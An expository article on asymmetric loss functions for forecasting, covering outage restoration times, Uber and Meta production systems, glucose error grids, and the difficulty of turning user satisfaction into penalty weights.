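# Asymmetric loss functions built from user satisfaction data

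## Forecasts, errors and the steps from wishes to a score

An asymmetric loss function scores predictions by penalising a miss in one direction more than an equal miss in the other. Such functions are used where people have to wait, such as for power to return after a storm or for a doctor to call the next patient. Designers of these systems often say that the extra weight reflects what the people waiting will tolerate. Turning that tolerance into the number a computer minimises takes several steps, and information can be lost at each one.

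During a storm outage, the electricity company publishes one time at which it expects to restore supply, and a household has to plan around it. CDC's *What to Do to Protect Yourself During a Power Outage*, a guide from the US public health agency, lists some of the deadlines the household faces. A closed refrigerator keeps food safe for up to 4 hours, a full freezer for 48 and a half-full one for 24. The guide advises throwing out refrigerated medicines after a day or more without power, unless the label says otherwise, and going to friends or a shelter if the house gets too hot or too cold. People who depend on an oxygen concentrator have less leeway, and Harvard Health's *How to protect your health in a power outage* passes on a physician's advice to keep enough battery power for at least 48 hours. McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026), in *The association between power outages and cardiovascular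 and respiratory hospitalizations*, found that among older Americans, outages of eight hours or more were associated with a small rise in emergency admissions for heart and lung disease.

In each of these decisions, people compare a deadline with a guess about when the power will return. In January 2026, people in Nashville had to decide without that guess after an ice storm cut off power to more than 230,000 customers of the Nashville Electric Service. The utility's own plan called for a predicted restoration time within 24 hours, but *NES failed to follow its own communication plan after ice storm* (Axios, 2026) reports that the prediction took six days to appear, while displaced residents waited in hotels and city shelters, wondering when they could go home. WPLN reported that some households waited two weeks for power. PA Consulting, which reviewed the utility's response, concluded that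 the missing estimates had made it harder for customers to plan.

A published restoration time can also be badly wrong. Ofgem (2022), the British energy regulator, asked people who had long outages after Storm Arwen what information they had needed most. They mainly said the expected restoration time, and they criticised the accuracy of the times they were given.

### One published time, many possible outcomes

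Statisticians call a single published value a *point forecast*. Suppose the power fails at noon and the utility announces that it will be back at 4 pm, a forecast of 4 hours. The *error* is the forecast minus the outcome. If the power returns at 7 pm, the error is 4 − 7 = −3 hours, an *under-prediction*. If it returns at 1 pm, the error is 4 − 1 = +3 hours, an *over-prediction*. The names are easy to swap because when power returns late, the forecast was too low, which makes it an *under*-prediction.

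At noon, nobody knows which of these will happen. A *distribution* describes the uncertainty by giving a probability to each range of possible outcomes. A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the outcomes falls. If 90% of outages like this one end within 14 hours, 14 hours is the 90% quantile. The 50% quantile, by which half the outages have ended, is called the *median*.

One distribution will serve as a running example. Let the remaining time of an outage follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 hours, which means that the probability of still being in the dark after t hours is e^(−t/6). Setting this equal to one half gives the median:

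t = 6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.16 hours, or about 4 hours and 10 minutes.

The median is well below the mean because a minority of very long outages raises the mean. About 51% of these outages last longer than the refrigerator's four hours, 37% longer than six hours, and 2% longer than a day.

The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so the remaining time averages 6 hours however long the outage has already lasted. If the power is still out at the announced time, a household can expect to wait another 6 hours on average, whatever time was announced.

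This exponential curve makes the arithmetic easy, but *Data-Driven Outage Restoration Time Prediction via Transfer Learning with Cluster Ensembles* (2021) cautions that real restoration times may not follow any pattern fixed in advance. The curve is still a reasonable choice. The best comparison comes from *Predicting Estimated Times of Restoration for Electrical Outages Using Longitudinal Tabular Transformers* (Bogireddy, Muthukaruppan and Carls, 2025), which describes a prediction model built at the US utility group Exelon. At the group's six operating companies, the median outage lasted between 3.45 and 6.33 hours. The 90% quantile was more than three times the median at every company, and more than six times at one of them. For an exponential, the ratio is 3.3. The running example is about right for a typical outage but, for at least one of these companies, makes long outages much too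 short.

### What a symmetric loss assumes

If the utility can publish only one number from this distribution, the right choice depends on how it weighs errors. A *loss function* is a rule that gives each error a penalty, and *training* a model means adjusting it until the average penalty over past cases is small. An *evaluation score* is a number computed from finished forecasts to compare models. It may use the same rule as training or a different one.

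The two standard rules are the squared error and the absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed a year of leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found squared error the most popular, followed by absolute error. Both ignore the sign of the error, so three hours late and three hours early each give a loss of 3 under absolute error and 9 under squared error.

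The two rules nonetheless lead to different announcements. Start with absolute error, and imagine moving the forecast one minute later. Every outage that ends before the forecast now has an error one minute larger, and every outage that ends after it has an error one minute smaller. The move pays as long as more than half of the outages end after the forecast, and it stops paying at the median, 4.16 hours. Under squared error the big misses count for more, so the rare long outages drag the forecast upwards. For a forecast of x hours the average squared error in the running example is

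36 + (x − 6)²,

where 36 is the variance of the outage times, which no forecast can remove. The sum is smallest at x = 6, the mean.

| Forecast | Outages that outlast it | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.16 hours (median) | 50% | 4.16 hours | 39.4 |
| 6 hours (mean) | 37% | 4.41 hours | 36.0 |

So the same knowledge of the same outage produces two "best" forecasts almost two hours apart, and each one loses under the other's rule.

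This causes trouble when people compare forecasters. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products that fail after some months and gave two imaginary forecasters the same partial information about each. The remaining uncertainty followed an exponential distribution with a mean of one month. One forecaster knew this, while the other believed the mean was half a month and so expected every failure too soon. When both announced their means, squared error put the correct forecaster ahead, at 0.987 against 1.229, but absolute error put the mistaken one ahead, at 0.706 against 0.729. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which for that exponential is 0.69 months, and the mistaken mean of 0.5 is closer to it than the correct mean of 1. When both announced medians instead, absolute error put the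 correct forecaster ahead.

Gneiting concludes from cases like this that it is not meaningful to ask for "some" forecast and then score it with "some" function. The forecaster has to know the function in advance or be told which feature of the distribution to report.

Matching a forecast to a rule still leaves open which rule is right for the household. Choosing a symmetric loss involves an assumption about the users, even when nothing is known about them. Training on absolute error, for example, assumes that an hour late and an hour early do equal harm. In the earlier example, the announced time was 4 pm. If the power returns at 7 pm, the food in the refrigerator is three hours past its limit and the household should throw out whatever is perishable. If the power returns at 1 pm, somebody may have bought a bag of ice for nothing. Over-prediction can also do serious harm, as when a family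 hears "two days", pays for a hotel and moves a relative's oxygen equipment, then learns that the lights came on that evening. But there is no reason to expect the two kinds of harm to be equal hour for hour.

Summary statistics can also hide the direction of an error. In its review of Storm Arwen, Ofgem found that 28% of customers had been given a restoration time that was wrong by more than 24 hours. The figure doesn't show how many of them got their power back more than a day late and how many more than a day early.

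Sometimes it is worse for an event to come early than late. *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages* (Ibrahim, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) studies traffic lights that broadcast how long the current colour will last, so that cars can adjust their speed. If a green light ends sooner than announced, the driver may have to slam on the brakes. Over-prediction is therefore the dangerous error here, whereas power that returns earlier than announced is mostly good news. The paper notes that absolute error treats both directions as equally harmful, and proposes a loss with a separate weight for each. The forecast that minimises the expected loss is again a quantile, but in general no longer the median.

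In their example, one street's green light ends at the same moment as another street's red. Drivers on the two streets may weigh the same error in opposite ways and so prefer different forecasts of the same event, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the intersection might broadcast more than one forecast. They relied on common sense, rather than measurement, to decide how drivers weigh these errors. That is reasonable for hard braking but much less reliable for something like judging exactly how bad an hour's delay in restoring power is.

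### Five links from the household to the score

A designer who wants better than common sense has to get the weights from the users somehow. The usual route joins five things together.

The first step is the *true objective*, which is what users want from the forecast, whether or not anyone has measured it. For the household, this is something like making decisions about food, medical equipment and leaving home that it won't have reason to regret. The utility cannot observe this directly, so it asks customers how satisfied they were, and their answers are the *reported satisfaction*. An analyst then compares the answers with the errors those customers experienced and draws a *tolerance curve*, which shows how satisfaction changes with the size and direction of the error. An engineer turns the curve into a formula that a computer can minimise, called the *training loss*. When the model is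 finished, someone computes an *evaluation score* to decide whether it beats the alternatives.

All five appear in the Exelon work. Bogireddy and colleagues begin from the decisions that households make based on the published restoration time. They read an internal customer survey as showing that satisfaction drops sharply when power returns later than promised, while customers tolerate early restoration up to a point. They express this as a penalty that is heavier for under-prediction, and train the model on a smoothed version of it plus some extra terms, one of which discourages jumps in the published time between updates. They compare the model with others using several scores, including the average penalty and a count of how often forecasts miss in a way customers are thought to mind. They weight these scores by the number of customers affected and by how long each estimate stood. The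 training loss and the evaluation scores are therefore closely related but not identical.

Everything in the chain after the true objective is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A loss or score is *faithful* if it ranks forecasts in the same order as the true objective would, including forecasts that a computer produced by minimising that loss or score. Including these forecasts makes the condition stricter, because a score might correctly rank ordinary forecasts, such as those a dispatcher would make after looking at the damage, and still misrank a forecast that an optimiser found by minimising the score.

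When a designer says that the weights in a loss function come from what customers tolerate, the claim is secure only if every step from the customers' experience to the score is sound. Customers may answer a survey honestly, but their answers may reflect something other than whether the forecast helped them. An analyst may fit the wrong curve to good answers, or an engineer may simplify a good curve into a formula that behaves differently where it matters. Two such faults could cancel out, but nobody can plan on that.

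## What an asymmetric loss makes a model predict

Suppose the utility penalizes each hour of under-prediction five times as heavily as each hour of over-prediction. The *asymmetry ratio*, the first penalty divided by the second, is then 5. If power returns three hours later than predicted, the loss is 15, and if it returns three hours earlier, the loss is 3. A model trained on this loss will predict later times than a model trained on absolute error.

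### From a ratio to a quantile

The minute-by-minute argument that led to the median works here too. Call the ratio a, and move the forecast from x to one minute later. Every outage that ends before x now has an over-prediction one minute larger, which costs 1 unit. Every outage that outlasts x has an under-prediction one minute smaller, which saves a units. If F(x) is the share of outages that end by x, the move costs F(x) and saves a × (1 − F(x)). It stops paying when the two are equal:

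F(x) = a × (1 − F(x)), or F(x) = a / (a + 1).

So the best forecast is the a/(a+1) quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. A ratio of 1 gives the median again.

Forecasters call this rule the *pinball loss*. They usually write it with a weight of q on each hour of under-prediction and 1 − q on each hour of over-prediction. Only the ratio of the weights affects the best forecast, so q = 5/6 is equivalent to a ratio of 5. In general, a quantile level q implies a ratio of q/(1 − q), which is 9 for the 90% quantile, 19 for the 95% and 99 for the 99%. An engineer who picks the 95% quantile to be safe is therefore treating an hour late as 19 times as bad as an hour early, perhaps without noticing.

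In the running example, the share of outages that last longer than x hours is e^(−x/6). Setting this equal to 1/(a + 1) gives x = 6 × ln(a + 1).

| Asymmetry ratio | Quantile | Best forecast | Announced time, if power fails at noon | Share that return late | Average earliness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.2 hours | 4:10 pm | 1 in 2 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3 hours | 8:19 pm | 1 in 4 | 5.1 hours |
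| 5 | 83% | 10.8 hours | 10:45 pm | 1 in 6 | 6.9 hours |
| 8 | 89% | 13.2 hours | 1:11 am | 1 in 9 | 8.8 hours |

*Padding* means deliberately announcing a longer time than the median estimate, and a ratio of 5 produces 6.6 hours of it. Padding makes late returns rarer, but a household whose power is late still waits another 6 hours on average in every row of the table. At this ratio, five households in six get their power back early, after being told to expect an outage almost seven hours longer than the one they had.

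The same ratio produces much less padding when the utility knows more. Say a crew has found the fault and is sure the repair will take between 3 and 5 hours, with every length in between equally likely. The median is 4 hours and the 5/6 quantile is 4 hours and 40 minutes, so a ratio of 5 adds only 40 minutes.

### Biased on purpose

A forecast is *biased* if its average error is not zero. With a ratio of 5, the forecast in the running example is 10.75 hours and the average outage lasts 6, so the average error is +4.75 hours. This bias comes from minimizing the asymmetric loss, though analysts usually take an error like that as a sign that a model is broken.

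In a 1969 paper, reprinted as Granger (2001), *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, the economist Clive Granger argued that the costs of errors in economics and management are unlikely to be proportional to the square of the error and are often not symmetric. He advised adding a constant to an ordinary forecast, a method he described as useful but not optimal.

The constant is not enough because the right amount of bias depends on how uncertain each case is. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, proved this for any loss that depends only on the error. They define the error as outcome minus forecast, so positive errors are under-predictions.

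A variation on the running example shows what the constant gets wrong. Suppose half of all outages are quick repairs with a mean of 2 hours and half are slow repairs with a mean of 10. Each kind follows its own exponential distribution, and the overall mean is still 6. A dispatcher who knows which kind of repair it is could announce the mean for that kind, add the same 4.75 hours to both means, or announce the 5/6 quantile for each kind. With a ratio of 5, the average losses are:

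| Announcement | Quick repairs | Slow repairs | All outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each kind (2 and 10 hours) | 4.4 | 22.1 | 13.2 |
| Mean plus 4.75 hours (6.75 and 14.75 hours) | 5.2 | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| 5/6 quantile of each kind (3.6 and 17.9 hours) | 3.6 | 17.9 | 10.8 |

Granger's shortcut of adding a fixed margin to every estimate recovers more than half of the possible improvement, but it makes a utility's estimates for quick repairs worse than adding no margin. Christoffersen and Diebold found the same pattern with normally distributed outcomes, where a fixed margin does worse than the plain mean when uncertainty is low enough.

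### When large errors count for more

Pinball loss adds the same penalty for the tenth hour of delay as for the first. Those hours may not be equally bad for a household with a freezer full of food or a patient whose battery is running down. Several other families of loss functions let the penalty per hour vary with the size of the error.

The simplest squares the error and multiplies the square by a when the forecast was too low. The forecast that minimises this asymmetric squared error is an *expectile*, a quantity that Gneiting credits to Newey and Powell (1987). A quantile balances the number of outages on each side of the forecast, while an expectile balances hours. It is the point where a times the average lateness equals the average earliness, with an outage that wasn't late counting as zero lateness and an outage that wasn't early as zero earliness. In the running example this becomes

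6 × (a − 1) × e^(−x/6) = x − 6,

which has to be solved numerically. A ratio of 5, or level 5/6, gives 10.3 hours, slightly less than the 10.8 from pinball loss. The order depends on the ratio, however. At a ratio of 3 the expectile is 8.8 hours against 8.3 for the quantile, and at a ratio of 8 it is 11.8 against 13.2. "Late is five times as bad as early" is therefore not yet a specification, because it leaves open whether the five multiplies hours or squared hours.

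Expectiles also depend on how long the longest outages last. Taggart (2021) explains in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* that changing the tail of a distribution generally moves its expectiles but not a quantile elsewhere in the distribution. This matters when somebody extracts the data during a storm, while some outages are still running. If all of those have already lasted longer than the 5/6 quantile, the utility can compute that quantile without knowing when they will end, but it can't compute the expectile.

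**LINEX.** A steeper penalty comes from the *LINEX* loss, short for linear-exponential. For u hours of under-prediction (the outcome minus the forecast, so u is negative when the power returns early) the loss is

e^(c × u) − c × u − 1,

where c is a positive coefficient measured per hour. On the late side the exponential term soon takes over. On the early side it fades away and leaves something close to a straight line. Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, traces the formula to Varian, who proposed it in 1975 in work on real estate assessment, and cites Zellner's warning from 1986 that a sizeable coefficient leads to predictions quite different from those under squared error. The sign needs care. Tsionas measures a forecast error as forecast minus outcome, so a positive coefficient punishes over-prediction there, while in Christoffersen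 and Diebold's paper it punishes under-prediction. Anyone who copies a coefficient from one paper into the other's formula gets the asymmetry backwards.

Under LINEX, the ratio of late loss to early loss grows with the size of the error. With c = 0.1 per hour, the loss for being three hours late is 1.2 times the loss for being three hours early. The ratio is about two at ten hours and five at a full day.

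Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the best forecast:

x = (1/c) × ln(average of e^(c × outage time)).

For an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 hours, that average is 1/(1 − 6c). A coefficient of 0.1 therefore gives a forecast of 10 × ln 2.5 ≈ 9.2 hours. At 0.15 the forecast is 15.4 hours, and at 0.16 it is 20.1. At 1/6, about 0.167, the expected loss becomes infinite for every forecast, so no forecast is best. This happens because the probability that an outage lasts t hours shrinks like e^(−t/6) while the penalty grows like e^(c × t), and once c reaches 1/6, the penalty grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks.

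The optimiser returns a forecast even when the expected loss is infinite, because any file of past outages contains a longest one and so has a finite average loss. But a few extreme outages largely determine that forecast, and it tends to climb as the file grows. The textbook solution also hides the problem, because Christoffersen and Diebold derived it for normally distributed outcomes, where the best forecast is the mean plus c/2 times the variance. For the running example's mean of 6 and variance of 36, their formula gives 7.8 hours at c = 0.1, which is 1.4 hours too short, and a plausible-looking 9 hours at c = 1/6, where the expected loss is infinite. Waiting times have long tails, so LINEX is a risky choice for them unless somebody caps either the outage times or the penalty.

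Tsionas also shows how to estimate the coefficient from data by treating the loss as a description of how the errors are distributed. The estimate reflects how lopsided the errors are, not what users mind. A model's errors can be lopsided in one direction while its users care about errors in the other.

**Asymmetric Huber loss.** *Huber loss* grows with the square of the error up to a threshold δ and linearly beyond it. Taggart explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted the symmetric version for temperature forecasts. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the public forgave errors of about 1 °C but not errors of 4 or 5 °C, and that a 9-degree error hurt the Bureau's reputation hardly more than an 8-degree one. The team therefore wanted a score that rated five 1-degree errors as better than four perfect forecasts and a 4-degree error. The score also had to rate a 9-degree error and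 a perfect forecast as better than errors of 8 and 4 degrees. Absolute error fails the first test, squared error fails the second, and Huber loss with a threshold of 3 degrees passes both.

The asymmetric version multiplies the under-prediction side by a. Its best forecast satisfies the same balance of hours as an expectile, except that no single miss counts for more than δ hours:

a × average of (lateness, capped at δ) = average of (earliness, capped at δ).

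With a tiny δ, a miss counts the same whatever its size, and the forecast is the quantile. With a huge δ, the cap never applies, and the forecast is the expectile. At a ratio of 5 those are 10.8 and 10.3 hours. A δ in between can give a forecast outside that range, as Taggart illustrates with an exponential distribution. In the running example, a threshold of 2 hours gives 10.2 hours and a threshold of 6 hours gives 9.5, both below either end. At the 9.5-hour forecast, the 6-hour cap removes 37% of the average lateness but only 18% of the average earliness, which weakens the pull towards a longer time. An engineer might well replace pinball loss with its Huber version because a smooth curve is easier to train on. With the ratio still at 5 and a 6-hour threshold, that change would shorten the announced time by more than an hour.

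A different family adds a threshold below which errors cost nothing, which raises questions of its own when the threshold comes from customers' answers.

### How to score a forecast that is biased on purpose

The usual scores penalize a forecast for being too high, even when that is intentional. In the example of quick and slow repairs, the dispatcher knows which kind each outage is and announces the 5/6 quantile, which is 3.6 hours for a quick repair and 17.9 hours for a slow one. A competing website lacks this information and shows "6 hours" for every outage.

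| Evaluation score | Dispatcher | Website | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 84.6 | 68.0 | Website |
| Average absolute error | 6.8 hours | 5.6 hours | Website |
| Average pinball loss, ratio 5 | 10.8 | 16.8 | Dispatcher |

The website scores better twice, although it has no information about the individual outage. The squared error of any forecast includes the square of its bias, and the dispatcher's bias on slow repairs is almost eight hours. A utility that trained its model with an asymmetric loss and then chose a supplier by squared error could end up buying the website's forecasts.

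To prevent this, Gneiting requires that forecasters know in advance either the scoring function or the quantity wanted. He calls a scoring function *consistent* for a quantity if forecasting that quantity minimizes the expected score, whatever the distribution. Pinball loss with a ratio of 5 is consistent for the 5/6 quantile, squared error for the mean, and absolute error for the median. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a pessimist who announced 0.05 every day had a lower absolute error (0.96) than a statistician who announced the true mean (0.97).

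Some popular scores contain an asymmetry that nobody chose. Gneiting cites four surveys of forecasting in businesses, and in three of them the most common measure was the absolute percentage error, the size of the error divided by the outcome. It favours forecasts that are far too low, because forecasting a long outage when the actual one is very short produces an enormous percentage error. In the running example, a few outages end almost at once, and the average percentage error is infinite for any forecast above zero. The best-scoring forecast would therefore be zero, which means always announcing that the power is coming back immediately.

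Naming the quantity removes most of this trouble, but scores that are consistent for the same quantity can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. Gneiting describes many consistent scores for any given quantile. A utility could apply pinball loss to the logarithm of the hours, so that an hour's delay weighs more on a two-hour forecast than on a twenty-hour one. The best forecast in the running example would still be 10.8 hours, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasters could change. Taggart found a case of this in two years of maximum temperature forecasts for Sydney. The meteorologists were clearly ahead of the automated system on a Huber score, but the automated system was slightly ahead on another score consistent for the same quantity, by a margin that could have been chance. A faithful score therefore needs the right quantile, but a score with the right quantile can still rank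 real forecasters differently from the way users would.

### Arrival times at Uber and upgrades at Meta

Two large companies have described systems that use these losses in production. Unlike the Exelon model's weights, theirs do not come from a survey of users.

*DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya et al., 2022) describes the model that predicts arrival times for Uber's rides and deliveries. A route planner first adds up the expected travel time along each stretch of road, and a neural network then predicts a correction. The network is trained with an asymmetric Huber loss, which has two parameters. The threshold δ controls how much outliers affect the loss, and ω is the weight on over-prediction. Under-prediction has weight 1 − ω, so the asymmetry ratio is (1 − ω)/ω. A ratio of 5 would need ω = 1/6.

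Uber's engineers wanted both parameters, ω and δ, because different parts of the business need different predictions from the same model. Fare calculations need the mean, which corresponds to ω = 1/2 and a large δ. Times shown to customers may call for quantiles or expectiles, since arriving late is worse than arriving early. For deliveries, the company tracks the average absolute error and also the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of absolute errors fall below, because extreme errors spoil the customer's experience. Each setting of ω and δ serves only one of these needs. For example, a time padded to avoid disappointing riders would overcharge them if it were used for the fare.

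Hu and colleagues publish no values for either parameter. They base their argument on business goals and the problems lateness generally causes. In a test on a week of requests from around the world, the network reduced the route planner's average absolute error by 7.8%, compared with 5.1% for the type of model Uber had used before. The paper's accuracy scores don't account for the direction of the error, so they show that the predictions got closer to the truth, but not whether the asymmetry helped the people waiting.

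Meta's system, Acela, gives better evidence because its designers also measured the outcome the forecasts were meant to improve. In *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2022) study how long server upgrades take. The figures here are from the version for the 2026 MLSys conference. Meta takes a group of servers out of service for a fixed window and aims to finish at least 95% of the scheduled upgrades within it. If a forecast is too short, the scheduler packs in too much work, and servers that miss the deadline are sent to repair even when nothing is wrong with them. If it is too long, part of the window goes unused. Meta had been assuming the worst case for every upgrade and used only 20 to 40% of the window on average.

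Acela trains models with pinball loss at several quantile levels and chooses among them with a separate score. If a model over-predicts at least 95% of the upgrades in a validation set, its score is its average absolute error. If it falls short, the score multiplies that error by a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The score includes absolute error because a model could otherwise meet the 95% target by predicting extremely long durations. Meta's old worst-case estimates had an absolute error at least 38 times that of any alternative tested.

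Ding and colleagues then compared pinball loss with squared error, absolute error and symmetric Huber loss. Acela's average absolute error was 1.2 to 2.4 times worse than with the symmetric losses, but the symmetric models over-predicted only about half of the upgrades, and only Acela reached the 95% target. In a simulation on one group of servers with 14,515 requested upgrades, a model of the same type trained on squared error scheduled 12,041 and completed 11,941. Acela scheduled fewer (11,972) but completed more (11,963), because its cancellation rate was about a tenth as high. In real operation, Acela completed 41% more upgrades than the worst-case scheduler and reduced the cancellation rate by a factor of 2.4.

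The 95% target is Meta's own operating rule, and the score drops sharply for models that miss it. For upgrades of network cards, the best model trained at the 95% quantile over-predicted 94% of cases, with an average error of 82. Because it missed the target by one percentage point, Acela rejected it in favour of a model trained at the 99% quantile, which over-predicted practically every case and had an average error of 196. This raised the asymmetry ratio from 19 to 99. Nobody at Meta had to believe that a late upgrade was 99 times as bad as an early one, and the system's justification is its scheduling results, not the ratio. A utility has no such record of completed jobs to check its announcements against, so it has to derive its ratio from what people say or do about being kept waiting.

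## Ways of learning how people weigh errors

To learn how its customers weigh errors, a utility can ask them to rate hypothetical errors, ask how satisfied they were after errors they experienced, or let them choose between forecasters with different track records. It can also infer from old forecasts which errors the forecasters were trying to avoid. These methods produce risk categories, scores out of ten, choices or a record of past errors, and the analyst needs an assumption to turn any of them into a ratio of weights.

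### Rating imagined errors

People with diabetes take insulin when their glucose meter reads high and sugar when it reads low, so an error of a given size can be harmless at one glucose level and dangerous at another. *Error Grid Analysis* (Benesch, 2017) describes one of the worst cases, in which the meter shows more than 180 mg/dL while the true value is below 70, and the patient injects insulin that lowers it further. An *error grid* is a chart with the true value on one axis, the reading on the other and a risk level at every point. It can show how the asymmetry changes with the true value, which a tolerance curve drawn from the error alone cannot.

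Five experts at the University of Virginia drew up the Clarke grid in 1987, and the later Parkes grid averaged the judgments of 100 physicians. The Surveillance Error Grid of 2014 used a larger survey, and *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) explains how the team merged the answers. Each of 206 diabetes clinicians considered two of four imaginary patients. For each patient, the clinician wrote down which glucose levels call for emergency treatment of low glucose, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin (or exercise and less food), and emergency treatment of high glucose. The clinician then rated the risk of taking one action when the true value called for another, from "none" (0) to "extreme" (4).

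One clinician's answers therefore form 25 rectangles, each with a single risk level. The team averaged the risk levels across all 412 sets of answers at every pair of whole numbers from 20 to 600 mg/dL. The resulting 581 × 581 = 337,561 averages form an almost smooth surface.

Averaging clinicians' ratings can create a gradual slope that appears in no individual clinician's ratings. Suppose the true value is 60, and everybody agrees that leaving it untreated is a moderate risk, coded 2. Half the clinicians would give sugar for any reading below 70, the other half for any reading below 80. A reading of 65 scores 0, because both halves treat it, and a reading of 85 scores 2, because neither does. A reading of 75 scores 2 from the first half and 0 from the second, for an average of 1, or "slight", a rating nobody gave. The averaged surface seems to show risk rising gradually with the error,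 but in this example the slope comes entirely from disagreement about the threshold for treatment.

The coding makes four slight risks equal to one extreme risk, which is also an assumption, because the clinicians only ranked the categories. The ratings are also based on the assumption that the patient acts on the reading. Kovatchev and colleagues point out that a wrong reading only occasionally leads to the wrong treatment, since people also consider their experience and circumstances.

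*The surveillance error grid* (2014), which introduced the grid, reports that the boundaries between actions were consistent across the four patients. Adult and paediatric specialists did not differ significantly, and neither did four types of clinician. US and non-US clinicians differed slightly, but the panel thought the differences too small to justify separate grids. These comparisons use group averages, so they don't show how much two clinicians of the same type and country might disagree.

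The ratings also hold only for the kind of patient the raters had in mind. Children with congenital hyperinsulinism have severe and unpredictable spells of low glucose. For most of them, missing a high level matters little, but missing a low one can be dangerous. For *The hypoglycaemia error grid*, Worth, Dunne and colleagues (2022) therefore surveyed all 14 consultants who regularly treat the condition at the UK's two specialist centres. Each consultant divided glucose levels into five ranges and rated the possible mismatches from no risk to severe risk. The researchers averaged the ratings at 10,000 combinations of true value and reading. Where the average left a staggered border between risk levels, they chose where to draw a straight line and asked experts to approve it. They published no measure of how far the 14 consultants disagreed.

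They then tried several grids on 1,441 pairs of readings from ten patients who wore a glucose sensor and also pricked their fingers. In 104 of these pairs, the sensor missed a glucose level below 3.5 mmol/L (63 mg/dL).

| Grid | Missed lows rated "no risk" | All readings rated moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 53 of 104 | 7.4% |
| Parkes | 84 of 104 | 2.0% |
| UK hypoglycaemia grid | 0 of 104 | 4.7% |

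A manufacturer that tuned its sensor to the Parkes grid would have had almost no reason to fix the fault these families fear most. The bottom-right figure also depends on which readings are included. When Worth and colleagues kept only the 528 pairs with at least one value below 4 mmol/L, the range where accuracy matters to these patients, the share at moderate risk rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

The choice of panel seems to matter less when the patients are closer to those the raters imagined. Janssen, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, scored 113 sensor readings taken at the end of operations, about a quarter of them on patients with diabetes. On the Clarke grid, which came from five experts, 85 readings fell in the no-risk zone, compared with 91 on the Surveillance Error Grid, which came from 206 clinicians. Newborns also lack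 a grid of their own, so *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* (2025) used the Parkes grid and warns that this grid may misjudge the accuracy newborns need.

### From a risk surface to a score

Designers of glucose prediction models have borrowed these surfaces, treating the predicted value as if it were a meter reading. In *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2019) looked up the risk of each prediction on the Surveillance Error Grid, filling in values between neighbouring cells, and averaged the risks. Their network predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead for six patients. Using the clinicians' weights changed which patient had the worst results. Patient 575 had the highest root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error),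 at 21.7 against 20.3 for patient 591, but patient 591 had the highest average risk, at 0.256 against 0.224 for patient 575.

Applying the Surveillance Error Grid requires software. In 2024, Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues published a simpler successor in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*. A group of 89 experts smoothed the borders between its five zones, A to E, into straight lines. The zones apply to both meters and continuous sensors. In data from 18 meters, the change moved 2.6% of the readings between zones A and B, equally in both directions.

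*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) uses the new grid to evaluate models by the share of predictions in zone A, the zone without clinical risk. This share is easy to read but discards most of what the experts said, because a mild error in zone B and an extreme one in zone E each count as one miss. A model could raise its share in zone A by fixing many mild errors while making a few dangerous ones worse.

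Researchers often apply the clinicians' judgments only after training a model. In *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a public comparison of glucose forecasting models, the model with the largest share of forecasts in zone A was trained on plain squared error and also had the lowest overall root-mean-squared error. But at the lowest glucose levels, for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead, it was less accurate than a straight line drawn through the last 15 minutes of readings. Low values are rare in the data, so a model can have the lowest average error without being the most accurate where a mistake could do the most harm.

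### Satisfaction after real errors

Analysts can survey people who have just had an outage about errors they experienced rather than imagined ones. Exelon based its heavier penalty for late restoration on a customer survey. To derive weights from a tolerance curve drawn from such answers, analysts have to assume that the error caused the difference in satisfaction, which is doubtful because the length of the wait may also affect satisfaction.

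Suppose customers ignore the announced restoration time and rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and subtracting a quarter of a point for every hour without power. The utility announces 4.16 hours, the median in the running example, for every outage. Outages longer than that average 10.2 hours and the others average 1.8 hours, so customers whose power came back late give an average rating of about 7.5, and the rest give about 9.5. An analyst comparing the two groups would find a two-point penalty for lateness, even though the announcement had no effect on the ratings.

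Plotted hour by hour, the same answers form a straight line. Satisfaction falls by a quarter of a point for each hour late and rises by a quarter of a point for each hour early. Announcing a longer wait would not make these customers any happier, but the line, taken literally, implies that the utility should announce the longest wait possible, because satisfaction appears to rise without limit the earlier service returns.

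The natural remedy is to compare people who waited equally long but had been given different announced restoration times. This is impossible if everyone received the same announcement, because outages of the same length then also have the same error. When announcements differ, the utility company usually has a reason, such as worse damage on one street, and that damage may also affect satisfaction. Varying the announcement at random would separate its effect from that of the damage.

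Surveys also depend on memory. Suppose the power fails at noon, and the utility announces that it will return at 4 pm. At 3:30 the utility changes this to 8 pm, and the power returns at 7. The error is −3 hours for the first announcement and +1 hour for the second. A customer who answers a week later may remember either announcement, or neither, so the analyst can't even be sure of the direction of the error the customer is judging.

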